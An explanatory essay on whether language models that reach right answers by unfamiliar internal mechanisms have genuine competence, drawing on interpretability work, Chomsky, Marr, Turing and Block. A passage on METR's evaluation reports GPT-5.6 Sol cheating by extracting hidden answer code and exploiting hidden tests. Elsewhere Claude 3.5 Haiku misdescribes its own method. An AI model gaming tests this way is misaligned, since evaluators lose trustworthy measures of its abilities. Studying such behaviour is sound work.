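# Whether non-human mechanisms count as genuine competence in AI models

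## Performance, competence and mechanism

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside these models, often find that a model reaches correct answers by methods that aren't taught in school. They disagree about what this means for the model's abilities.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. Some of the model's internal steps estimate the total while others work out the last digit, and the two results together determine the answer. The model does not add the units, carry the one and then add the tens. When asked how it got the answer, however, it described that schoolbook method, although the tracing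 found the same internal steps as before.

A teacher who saw only this model's answer would be satisfied that it can add, but she might hesitate after seeing the working, either because it is strange or because she suspects that it will fail on some other sum. The general question is whether a model that gets right answers by an unfamiliar method has the competence we would credit to a person who gave the same answers, and which facts about the method, if any, decide this. The tracing concerns a small model that is now two years old and does not establish how the models of 2026 add, but the question arises for any model that gets its method from training and not from a teacher.

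### Competence and performance

The terms "competence" and "performance" come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Ordinary speech is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan. Many of these come from limited memory or lapses of attention, so they are poor evidence that the speaker doesn't know the language. Chomsky therefore took linguistic theory to be about an ideal speaker without such limits. Linguists, like children learning to talk, have to infer the underlying system of rules from imperfect performance.

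A grammar of this kind describes the structure of each sentence but not the steps by which a person produces or understands it. Chomsky therefore stressed that it is not a model of a speaker. He also thought that people may be quite wrong about their own competence, because they cannot become aware of most of the processes involved. If he is right, a false self-report, such as the model's description of carrying the one, is not by itself evidence against the ability it misdescribes.

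Critics have long used the distinction between performance and competence against neural networks, arguing that these systems capture patterns of usage but miss the competence that underlies it. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, thinks this dismissal may be premature. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, complained by contrast that researchers comparing people with machines had hardly used the distinction, and so read too much into the strange mistakes machines make. He defines competence as what a system knows, performance as what it does, and performance constraints as limits that keep it from showing what it knows.

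Performance on a test can overstate or understate competence. A student who has memorised a stolen answer key can pass an arithmetic exam without being able to add, while an anxious student who adds well at home can go blank and fail. Similarly, a model may give right answers because the test questions were in its training data, or because it uses a shortcut, a rule that works only while some coincidence in the data lasts. Test constraints can also hide a model's competence. For example, an image classifier may have to pick its answer from a fixed list of labels, where a person looking at the same picture could say anything. Firestone counts this among the constraints that can make similar competences look different.

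Researchers can test for hidden competence as they would with an anxious student, by removing the obstacle and testing again. Firestone gives two examples from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity, but poor control of their hands could explain that. When experimenters showed infants a kind of puppet show in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated unsupported, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, which showed that they expected unsupported objects to fall. The same procedure gave the opposite result with the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language, but he acquired only a small vocabulary and never learned the syntax. Firestone concludes, with some caution, that the linguistic competence really is missing in this case.

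A new set of questions works well for catching someone who cheated with a stolen answer key. It works less well when an odd method keeps passing, because no failure exposes the method and the observer has to decide whether oddness alone is a fault. The opening addition example is one of these harder cases.

Chomsky and Firestone both define competence through knowledge, which is an awkward term for machines because people dispute whether they know anything. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2026) refer to capacities instead. On definitions adapted from theirs, performance is how closely a system's behaviour on a task meets a standard of success, and competence is the system's underlying capacity to meet that standard under suitable conditions. Neither definition requires a mind. But whether a system counts as competent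 depends on which conditions are considered suitable. If they make too little allowance for anxiety, the anxious student counts as unable to add, and if they include any amount of help, everyone counts as able to.

Judgements of competence also depend on whether the system is taken to be the model or the whole product. Many products of 2026 combine a language model with ordinary code that wraps around it, prepares its input and calls outside tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness. A product whose harness passes 36 + 59 to a calculator can add reliably, but this doesn't show whether the model can add on its own.

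### Three levels of description

Here, a mechanism is the internal computation that produces a behaviour. The vision scientist David Marr held in *Vision* (1982) that any such computation has three levels of description, which the teaching page *Marr's Levels of Analysis* illustrates with a cash register. The computational level covers what the register computes, which is addition, and the laws addition obeys, such as that adding zero changes nothing and that the order of the numbers makes no difference. The algorithmic level covers the steps, in which the register adds the least significant digits first and carries when their sum exceeds 9. The implementation level covers the wires and transistors that perform those steps.

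A child who has learned column addition computes the same thing as the cash register by the same steps, and differs from it only in material. Claude 3.5 Haiku runs on transistors, as the register does, and computes the same thing for the sums it gets right, but it uses different steps.

This is why the dispute is about the algorithmic level, meaning the steps a system takes. Hardly anyone would deny that a cash register adds merely because it has no neurons, and a right answer already shows agreement about what is being computed, at least for the sums someone has tried. The older definitions offer limited help in deciding whether the steps matter. Chomsky's grammar leaves the procedure open and so is closest to the computational level, which suggests that they are irrelevant. But he also insisted that linguistics studies a mental reality underlying behaviour, and that habits and dispositions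 to respond can only be evidence for it, so people who think the internal process matters can cite him too.

### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all modern language models are transformers, a neural network design introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. It turns each token in the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment to each vector and adds it. Engineers call the running total at each position the residual stream. Later layers can use whatever earlier layers added, unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

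The adjustments come from components of two kinds. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The MLP (short for "multi-layer perceptron") works on one position at a time and transforms what it finds there. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing *x* for the vector at one position, a typical layer performs two updates:

*x* ← *x* + Attention(*x*, vectors at earlier positions)

*x* ← *x* + MLP(*x*)

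When the input is "36+59=", the network predicts the next token from the vector at the equals sign, so attention must bring information about both numbers to that position, where the MLP layers can combine it. After the last layer, the network converts that vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, often the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

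Nobody programs a procedure for addition into a language model. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, of which a large model has billions, to improve its predictions of the next token. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the training objective reveals little about how a model fulfils it. A model that predicts arithmetic text well might have stored many sums or learned a method for calculating them, and we have to examine its internal workings to find out which.

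Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model can do column addition digit by digit in its output, while the computation that produces each digit remains as unfamiliar as before. Lindsey and colleagues studied the computation within single passes through the layers.

### How researchers find mechanisms

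Researchers can read and alter every number in a network, which no one can do with a brain. Interpreting those numbers is still hard, because a single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. One suspected reason is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them.

For this reason researchers look for features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that stand for some property of the input or the coming output. The best-known example is a Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Beckmann and Queloz use it to explain two checks. A feature is sensitive if it becomes active whenever its subject comes up, and this one did so for descriptions in several languages and for images. It is specific if it is most active only when its subject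 comes up. If this one were just as active for other bridges or famous landmarks, it might be a feature for those broader categories. A pattern that passes both checks reliably accompanies its subject, but the model may or may not use it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given property off a model's internal activity, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. When a probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity contains the information in a form that the classifier can recover. But the model may never use that information, and a sufficiently powerful probe may compute the property from cruder information.

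Researchers have to interfere with a pattern to show that it matters. One method is ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see what depends on it. A change in the output shows that the part was contributing to it in that setting, but no change may mean either that the part is idle or that another part has compensated. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger intervention, pushing features below zero, on an unfinished sentence whose next word should be the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally completes it with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Dallas, those for Texas weakened, those for "say a capital" changed little, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

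Activation patching is more precise. The researcher replaces internal activity in one run of the model with the corresponding activity from another run. If the output changes to match the run that supplied the activity, that activity carries the information that makes the two runs differ. Lindsey and colleagues did this with features. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A stored association between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not explain this result, so the model must have been using an intermediate step that represented the state.

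Researchers use tests like these to establish a circuit, a small set of connected model parts that carries out a particular computation. Here the circuit runs from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas together with "capital" to Austin. A well-tested circuit proves that the computation takes place on the inputs examined, but other mechanisms may also contribute. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut at work beside the two-step route. Extreme interventions are also weaker evidence about what a feature does in ordinary use. When Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet responded that it was the bridge, which shows that the feature can drive the output but says less about its usual role.

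Most mechanisms in large models remain unknown, and the known ones are not a representative sample. Lindsey and colleagues traced their circuits in a replacement model, a more readable approximation of the original with 30 million features, and then tested the results on the original. They took the attention patterns as given and did not explain them. They estimated that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from these successes. So a traced mechanism can be good evidence that a model does something in a certain way, but failing to find one is very weak evidence that none exists.

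### Anthropomorphism and its opposite

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits to things that lack or may lack them. It is easy to do with a system that writes fluent prose, and experts can do it too. In the case of the opening sum, the anthropomorphic mistake would be to believe the model's claim that it carried the one because a person who said the same would probably be telling the truth.

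The opposite mistake is to hold a non-human system to an anthropocentric standard by requiring it to resemble people without a reason. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms. One is to overlook auxiliary factors, such as the answer format, that lower a model's score but aren't part of the competence being tested. The other, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to treat any departure from human strategy as proof that competence is lacking. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" (2013) for the related bias of scoring non-human performance against an inflated picture of what people can do. An example is faulting a model for slips in long sums while forgetting how often people make them.

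*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) counts the idea that language models should take benchmarks originally meant for humans among the field's anthropomorphic assumptions. Such benchmarks can lead an examiner to overestimate a model, if the examiner assumes that a pass means what it would mean in a person, but they can also lead the examiner to underestimate it. Competence is also different from likeness to people. Firestone, who writes about how far machines resemble us, notes that one can ask whether a system is truly intelligent without asking whether it is humanlike.

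The main views differ on how closely a model's processing must resemble a person's to count as competence. On one view, reliable performance is enough, so Claude 3.5 Haiku can add if it dependably gives right sums across the range of cases that matters, whatever happens inside it. On a second view, competence requires human-like processing, so the model's steps would have to resemble the ones people use to add. On a third view, the mechanism must be general but need not be human, so the model's steps would have to amount to a method that also works on unfamiliar sums, even if no person has ever used it.

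## The view that reliable performance is enough

Alan Turing gave this view its classic form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing argued that answering it based on the common use of the word "think" would require an opinion poll, which he considered absurd, so he asked instead whether a machine could do well in what he called the imitation game. In the usual version, now known as the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

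Turing saw that his test might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail to pass as a person because it thinks very differently from us. Turing called this a very strong objection, but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine does pass. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block takes Turing to mean that passing is sufficient for thinking, whatever happens inside the machine, but not necessary.

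### Why the method might not matter

We credit people with abilities without looking inside them. A teacher finds out whether a child can add by giving the child sums to do, and a driving examiner watches the candidate drive. Gilbert Ryle held in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that when we judge a performance intelligent, we are asking about capacities, skills and habits, not about causes. Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, applied the same thought to Martians and robots in 1976. He thought that if one of them used a human language as we do, we would be as justified in crediting it with implicit knowledge of that language as we are with a human speaker, even if its mechanisms were very different.

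In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) apply this standard to current models. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they weigh increasingly demanding evidence as we would for a person, from adequate conversation up to olympiad medals and PhD-level problems, and conclude that the best language models already meet the first two of three levels. The comparison with people has a weakness, because a teacher marking a child's sums can assume a great deal about how children work and where they go wrong, but can't assume the same about a model.

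Philosophers also point out that many different mechanisms can perform the same function, which they call multiple realisability. Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor made the idea central to the philosophy of mind. In the simplest version of functionalism, the theory built on this idea, a mental state is a state of an abstract machine. A table lists the machine's output and next state for each combination of state and input. The table includes nothing about neurons or transistors, so on this view anything that followed it would have the same mental states. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block traces this version to Putnam (1967) and Block and Fodor (1972).

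This shows that a system's material doesn't matter, but not that reliable performance is enough. Two systems can give the same outputs while passing through different states, and on Putnam's theory that could be a mental difference. Fodor himself criticised Ryle's position in *Psychological Explanation* (1968). A shopper who adds 36 and 59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1 is a better example for the claim that the steps don't matter either. She never carries a one, yet nobody would say that she can't add.

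The most practical argument comes from testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know, for example, whether the model can break into a computer network, and the network's owner suffers the same damage whatever the method. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, describes such evaluations as fundamentally behavioural, since testers watch what a model does and infer what it would do elsewhere. Some critics object that people attribute minds to things too readily. They recommend not counting behaviour as evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability, such as a connection between the model's words and the things they refer to.

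Rushing replies that this rule has an absurd consequence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a model has a 50% chance of having the theoretical feature, that the ability is impossible without the feature, and that half of the models with the feature have the ability. The model then has a 25% chance of having the ability. Suppose also that, if we knew the feature was present, a success on the test would raise the chance of the ability from 50% to 80%. The rule requires a success to leave the overall chance at 25%, so a success must lower the chance of the feature to about 31%, because 0.31 × 0.8 is roughly 0.25. A failure would then raise the chance of the feature, so we would have to treat failure as evidence of the feature that ability is supposed to require. This is a good reason to accept success as evidence of ability, but it doesn't show that ability is nothing more than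 success.

### A conditional definition of capability

"Reliable performance" remains vague until someone specifies which performances count and under what conditions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Their full definition, slightly reworded, is:

*A model is able to do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following holds reliably across test questions: whenever the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, the model succeeds at X.*

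The background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of picking tokens. For Harding and Sharadin, one suitable set of conditions is enough, so a model that fails with a clumsy prompt but succeeds with a better one has the capability. This is how they separate competence from performance. The part about explanation has the same role as trying does in a person, but it doesn't require the model to have a will. They suggest checking it by altering the input. The output should change if the task changes, but not if only the wording does.

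Their example is a model that is asked "What is 23 + 34?" and answers 57. If the model is adding, it should answer 58 when 23 becomes 24, and it should still answer 57 when asked for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer is still correct, but it will stay at 57 when 23 becomes 24, so a better explanation is that the model is repeating a number. If the prompt instead asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model may output 57 by chance, and rewording the prompt may change the number. The outputs in these last two cases don't count as attempts at addition, so the evaluator discards them.

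A model can pass this test without carrying the one. Claude 3.5 Haiku would pass if its answer to 36 + 59 rose from 95 to 96 when 36 became 37, stayed at 95 when the question was reworded, and followed the same pattern for other sums. The test can also expose some bad methods without an examination of the model's internals. BERT, an early language model, scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using simple rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which these rules give the wrong answer.

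Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries by their condition. If the forgeries merely happen to be the worn ones, he can't detect forgeries, because the coincidence may end. But if he had a rule of thumb that gave the right answer for every vase, they think it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries.

People who hold this view don't think behaviour settles everything. Two capabilities may produce the same outputs in all conditions, in which case no behavioural test could tell them apart. The best explanation of an output may also depend on the computation behind it, so an evaluator may sometimes have to look inside the model.

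### Block's lookup table

Block wanted to refute the idea that behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason. He first strengthened the idea by removing its reliance on human judges, who are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, for example, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and it was so convincing that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block then considered a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, and described a machine that fits this definition.

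1. A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible one-hour typed conversations is finite.
2. In some of these conversations, everything the second party types is sensible. A huge team of programmers could in principle list them all, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The machine stores this list. When someone types a sentence A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints the second sentence, B. When the person types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints the fourth sentence, and so on.
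4. The machine can therefore respond sensibly to anything for an hour, and the programmers could prepare it in the same way for a test of any other fixed length.
5. All it does is search a list, so in Block's words it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers.

If this is right, two systems could behave alike in every possible test even though only one is intelligent, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. Block calls this psychologism. He supports the fifth step with the case of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn how he does it, we stop crediting him with brilliant play, even though his moves are as good as we thought.

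The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. Block takes from the psychologist George Miller an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives

(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>

possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The machine could save space by storing a branching tree with only one reply to each remark. But if the other person types 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree still needs about (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>50</sup> = 10<sup>750</sup> branches.

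Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim, just as a definition of "life" that included paper clips would be wrong even if nobody had ever made a paper clip. He also considers Daniel Dennett's proposal to add to the definition that a system must avoid an exponential explosion in how much it has to search. Block points out that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adds it has already accepted that performance isn't enough.

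Block is right about the definition, but the size of the table still affects what we can infer from a real system's performance. A model with a trillion (10<sup>12</sup>) adjustable numbers has only one for every thousand of the 10<sup>15</sup> possible opening remarks, so it can't be storing a separate reply to each. Beckmann and Queloz note that people who see language models as mere collections of surface statistics are in effect treating them as real-world approximations of Block's machine. They think research on mechanisms makes this picture increasingly untenable, although models do memorise some text word for word. Reliable success over a vast range is therefore strong evidence against a pure lookup table, and this inference rests on a fact about mechanisms, that no physical table could be large enough.

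Block denies that his argument favours humans. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they aren't intelligent. His position rules out at least one kind of processing but doesn't require any particular kind. He says his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he can't say much more about it. So his argument gives no reason to deny that Claude 3.5 Haiku can add merely because it doesn't carry the one, but he also doesn't say how rich a method has to be.

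### Which successes count

Even someone who cares only about performance has to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another case, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

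| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same model on the same set of tasks.

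METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, so its standard of success already restricts how a model may succeed. This restriction follows from the purpose of the test and doesn't require the model to think like a person. A model that finds the expected answer in a hidden file hasn't shown that it can write the software. A tester who wanted to know whether the model can break out of a test environment could reasonably count the same run as a success.

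Harding and Sharadin's definition suggests that evaluators should discard runs in which the model was directed at something other than the task. But they warn that the evidence becomes less reliable as evaluators discard more runs. METR had this problem when it excluded cheating attempts, which left it with no data for several informative long tasks. This is why the interval around 71 hours is so wide.

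### When a method is strange but nothing has gone wrong

If a model has passed every test so far but researchers find that it uses an unfamiliar mechanism, someone who thinks reliable performance is enough may treat the strangeness as a reason to run more tests, especially on inputs where the method looks likely to fail. For instance, if Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates totals, a tester might try longer sums, where a small error in the estimate could make the answer wrong. A failure would narrow the range over which the model counts as able to add. But if careful testing finds no failure in the range that matters, the holder of this view has to say that the model can add over that range, however strange its method.

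Anyone who thinks reliable performance is enough must also accept some less welcome cases. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers (90 × 90), so a computer could easily store all their sums. If two-digit sums are the relevant range, then on this view a program that looks them up can add. Extending the range to twenty-digit numbers rules out this example, since there are more than 10<sup>39</sup> pairs, too many for any computer to store. But a person who denies that the small table can add, even when two-digit sums are all that anyone needs, requires something besides performance, such as a general method.

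## The view that competence requires human-like processing

One reason to deny that a table of two-digit sums can add is that people work sums out and the table doesn't. The extreme version of this view is that any difference between a system's processing and a person's shows that the system lacks the competence. By that standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku can't add, however many sums it gets right, because it estimates the total instead of carrying the one. If column addition is the human method, a shopper who adds 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1 can't add either.

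Few people argue in print that competence requires human-like processing, and even critics of neural networks don't make this claim. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes what machines would need in order to learn as we do, but it calls AI that doesn't imitate people "perfectly reasonable and useful". *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) ends by allowing that machines may have new modes of understanding.

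Evidence from language is a good reason to reject the strong claim that competence requires human-like processing. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people and models rated how natural sentences sound, sometimes after seeing a picture. Without a picture, the ratings of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, correlated with people's at 0.84. Pictures had little effect on people's ratings but pulled the model's towards the middle of the scale, probably because the model can't ignore a picture as people can. Models also match or beat people at making verbs agree with distant subjects. One explanation is that models have perfect access to earlier text, while human memory is limited. It would be odd to deny that models have grammatical competence because their memory is better.

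Four moderate claims keep part of the idea:

- Human processing is the only kind we know to generalise widely, so likeness to it is evidence of competence.
- Understanding consists in compact causal models of the kind people build.
- Words such as "reasoning" get their meaning from human cases.
- We can foresee a system's failures only if it fails as we do.

### Likeness as evidence of generalisation

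People who have learned to add can do sums they have never seen. If a model added the same way, we would have some reason to expect it to do so too. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think Like People*, Lake and colleagues supply the premise of this argument, that natural intelligence is the best example of intelligence so far. They conclude that working out how people solve hard problems will help to advance AI. Tenenbaum, one of the group, added in a talk of the same name that no machine yet had the flexible common sense of a one-year-old. Both the paper and the talk offer recommendations about how to build machines. Judging a finished machine by its likeness to people goes a step further.

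Lake and colleagues also explain why human learning carries over to new tasks. Infants expect objects to persist and other people to have goals. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can therefore infer that the figure on the screen is seeking rewards and avoiding punishments, and so work out which objects are good and which are bad. People also build new ideas from familiar parts and use old tasks to learn new ones faster. A machine with these ingredients would have the same basis for generalising.

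The standard reply is that the Wright brothers and others achieved flight when they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics, an analogy that Lake and colleagues themselves quote from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* gives examples from language models. Most models read text in fragments of words, which seems natural to people, but models that read raw bytes show promise in handling misspellings and different languages. Other researchers have let models reason in their internal activity instead of in written sentences. The paper also acknowledges that human analogies have been productive, and recommends using both human-inspired and other approaches.

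*Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017) accepts that reasoning with internal models is essential, but argues that machines should build those models themselves with minimal hand-engineering. *Building machines that adapt and compute like brains* (Kriegeskorte and Mok, 2017) considers human-like processing essential for cognitive science and computational neuroscience. A program that adds by a non-human method is a poor theory of how people add, but it can still be good at adding.

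Even if the premise is true, likeness matters most before anyone has run good tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human-like method has a 90% chance of being general and an unfamiliar one a 30% chance. Suppose also that a general method passes a demanding set of new problems 95% of the time, and a narrow method 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the method is general by 9.5:

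| Method | Before testing | After one pass | After a second, independent pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
| Unfamiliar | 30% | 80% | 97% |

The second set of problems has to differ enough from the first that a narrow method wouldn't pass both for the same reason. When testers can't devise such problems, similarity to human processing remains more useful as evidence of competence.

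The premise has also weakened since 2016. That year, Lake and colleagues listed language understanding and speech recognition among the things people did better than machines. Lappin, writing ten years later, finds that language models equal or surpass people on many linguistic tasks and recognise structures far beyond those in their training data. He is more doubtful about reasoning. BERT's scores for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell sharply on test sets unlike its training data, but stayed suspiciously high after researchers trained it on meaningless sentences.

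Lappin concludes that models rely mainly on sophisticated pattern recognition in reasoning tasks. His evidence is that they do worse on unfamiliar problems, which doesn't show that working differently from people is itself a warning sign. Most of the models in his reasoning examples, including BERT, Llama-2 and GPT-4o, are old by the standards of 2026. The decline also isn't always large. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, lost only about two points when researchers moved it between subfields of computer science.

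The claim would lose its support if systems with very unfamiliar methods generalised as widely as people do, or if models that worked more like us did no better on new problems than those that worked less like us. In some games, human-like answers are less correct. In a "beauty contest", each player picks a number and tries to come closest to a fixed fraction of the average. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reports that language models choose closer to the textbook solution than people do. Teo suspects that the models retrieve the solution from their training data, in which case the result is weak evidence of how widely they generalise.

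### Understanding as compact causal models

Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding develops towards highly compressed models of causes. They illustrate this with the history of astronomy. Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions with epicycles, which are circles whose centres move along other circles. Kepler replaced them with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by gravity. Highly compressed causal models need little data, contain few parts and make clear what depends on what. People can use them to predict what will happen if they intervene, reason about what would have happened otherwise, and explain their conclusions to others.

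Lake and colleagues draw a similar contrast between recognising patterns to predict and building models to explain. A system that only recognises patterns may predict well until the patterns change. Mitchell and Krakauer give an example from a test of arguments. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The system has to choose whether this argument depends on grand theft auto being a felony or not being one. Someone who knows what a felon is can see that it has to be a felony for the argument to work. BERT came close to human scores on this test, but researchers found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the items to remove these cues, BERT's score fell almost to chance.

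Neither paper says that all understanding must take this form. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding and leave open whether huge collections of statistical correlations could do what it does, or allow a kind of understanding that people lack. They ask whether it would then still make sense to call the correlations "spurious". One of their examples is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts protein structures.

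A preprint from 2025 raises a related doubt about the circuits that interpretability researchers find. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, uses "comprehension" for the ability to explain a procedure and "competence" for the ability to carry it out reliably. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a flawless explanation of how to compare decimals but answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Zhang also asked three models to multiply whole numbers without tools, either directly or with a correct breakdown into steps:

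| Model | 5-digit numbers, direct | 5-digit numbers, steps supplied | 10-digit numbers, steps supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5% | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

On the ten-digit problems, Gemini and Claude got 95–100% of the individual steps right but made errors in the final addition. When the models could use a calculator or write code, they reached perfect accuracy.

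Zhang argues that training rewards the right next token, so a network learns to link familiar patterns to their results instead of learning a procedure. A circuit could then be a set of pattern detectors working together. A feature might be active during multiplication, and multiplication might fail without it, even though the feature only detects that a multiplication is under way. Zhang offers this as an alternative reading of the evidence and proposes tests for it. A real procedure should still work when "3 + 5" becomes "three plus five", when irrelevant clauses are added, and when problems fall outside the training data.

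These are sensible tests, but Zhang's stronger conclusion, that the architecture makes exact multiplication impossible in a single pass, doesn't follow. Part of the argument is that multiplication lies outside TC<sup>0</sup>, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve and that limits what a transformer can do in one pass, but complexity theorists have known since the 1980s that multiplying two whole numbers lies inside this class. Training may still fail to find such a method, but the ten-digit failures don't show that it did, since a person who knows long multiplication can also make a mistake in the final addition. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores don't describe the best systems of 2026.

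Zhang's tests measure whether a method is general, not whether it is human. Whether a model is compact and causal does not depend on human-like processing either. If Martians had discovered Newton's laws by a mental process unlike ours, their model of the planets would be as compact and causal as ours and would support the same predictions. The words "of the kind people build" therefore add nothing to the requirement, which is for a certain kind of general mechanism that a neural network might have. Lake and colleagues themselves hope that future networks will learn such models.

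People can also be competent without understanding in this sense. Mitchell and Krakauer mention an old complaint that quantum mechanics lets physicists calculate without giving them conceptual understanding. Even if the complaint is fair, those physicists can still do the calculations. The meaning of "understanding" is also unsettled. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer don't define the word, and proposes a framework based on questions, answers and explanations, which evaluators can vary. An evaluator who cared about causes could ask what would happen if one of them changed.

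Researchers might examine a system and find only a sprawling mass of correlations, even though it predicts the effects of new interventions, answers questions about what would have happened otherwise, and explains its answers as well as an expert. This would be strong evidence that understanding doesn't require a compact causal model, at least if understanding is meant to explain those abilities. Researchers have started to use taxi routes and planetary orbits to test which kind of model a network learns when it is trained only to predict.

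### Words that come from human cases

On another view, it is a mistake to ask whether a language model understands anything. Mitchell and Krakauer report one scholar's opinion that intelligence and agency are "the wrong categories" for these systems, which are more like libraries or encyclopedias. A library contains knowledge, but people don't ask whether it understands its books. Mitchell and Krakauer also describe the argument that people know what a tickle is because they have bodies and have felt one, while a language model can only connect the word "tickle" with other words.

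A milder version of this view concerns what we infer when we use a word. If someone reasons her way to an answer, we expect her to be able to defend it, to notice if one of her premises turns out to be false, and to reason the same way tomorrow. In people these abilities usually go together. When we say that a model reasons, we may expect all of them after checking only one. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* recounts a 1985 warning by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that human terms mislead when we lose control of their connotations. The paper also found that the share of abstracts about language models with at least one anthropomorphic sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024.

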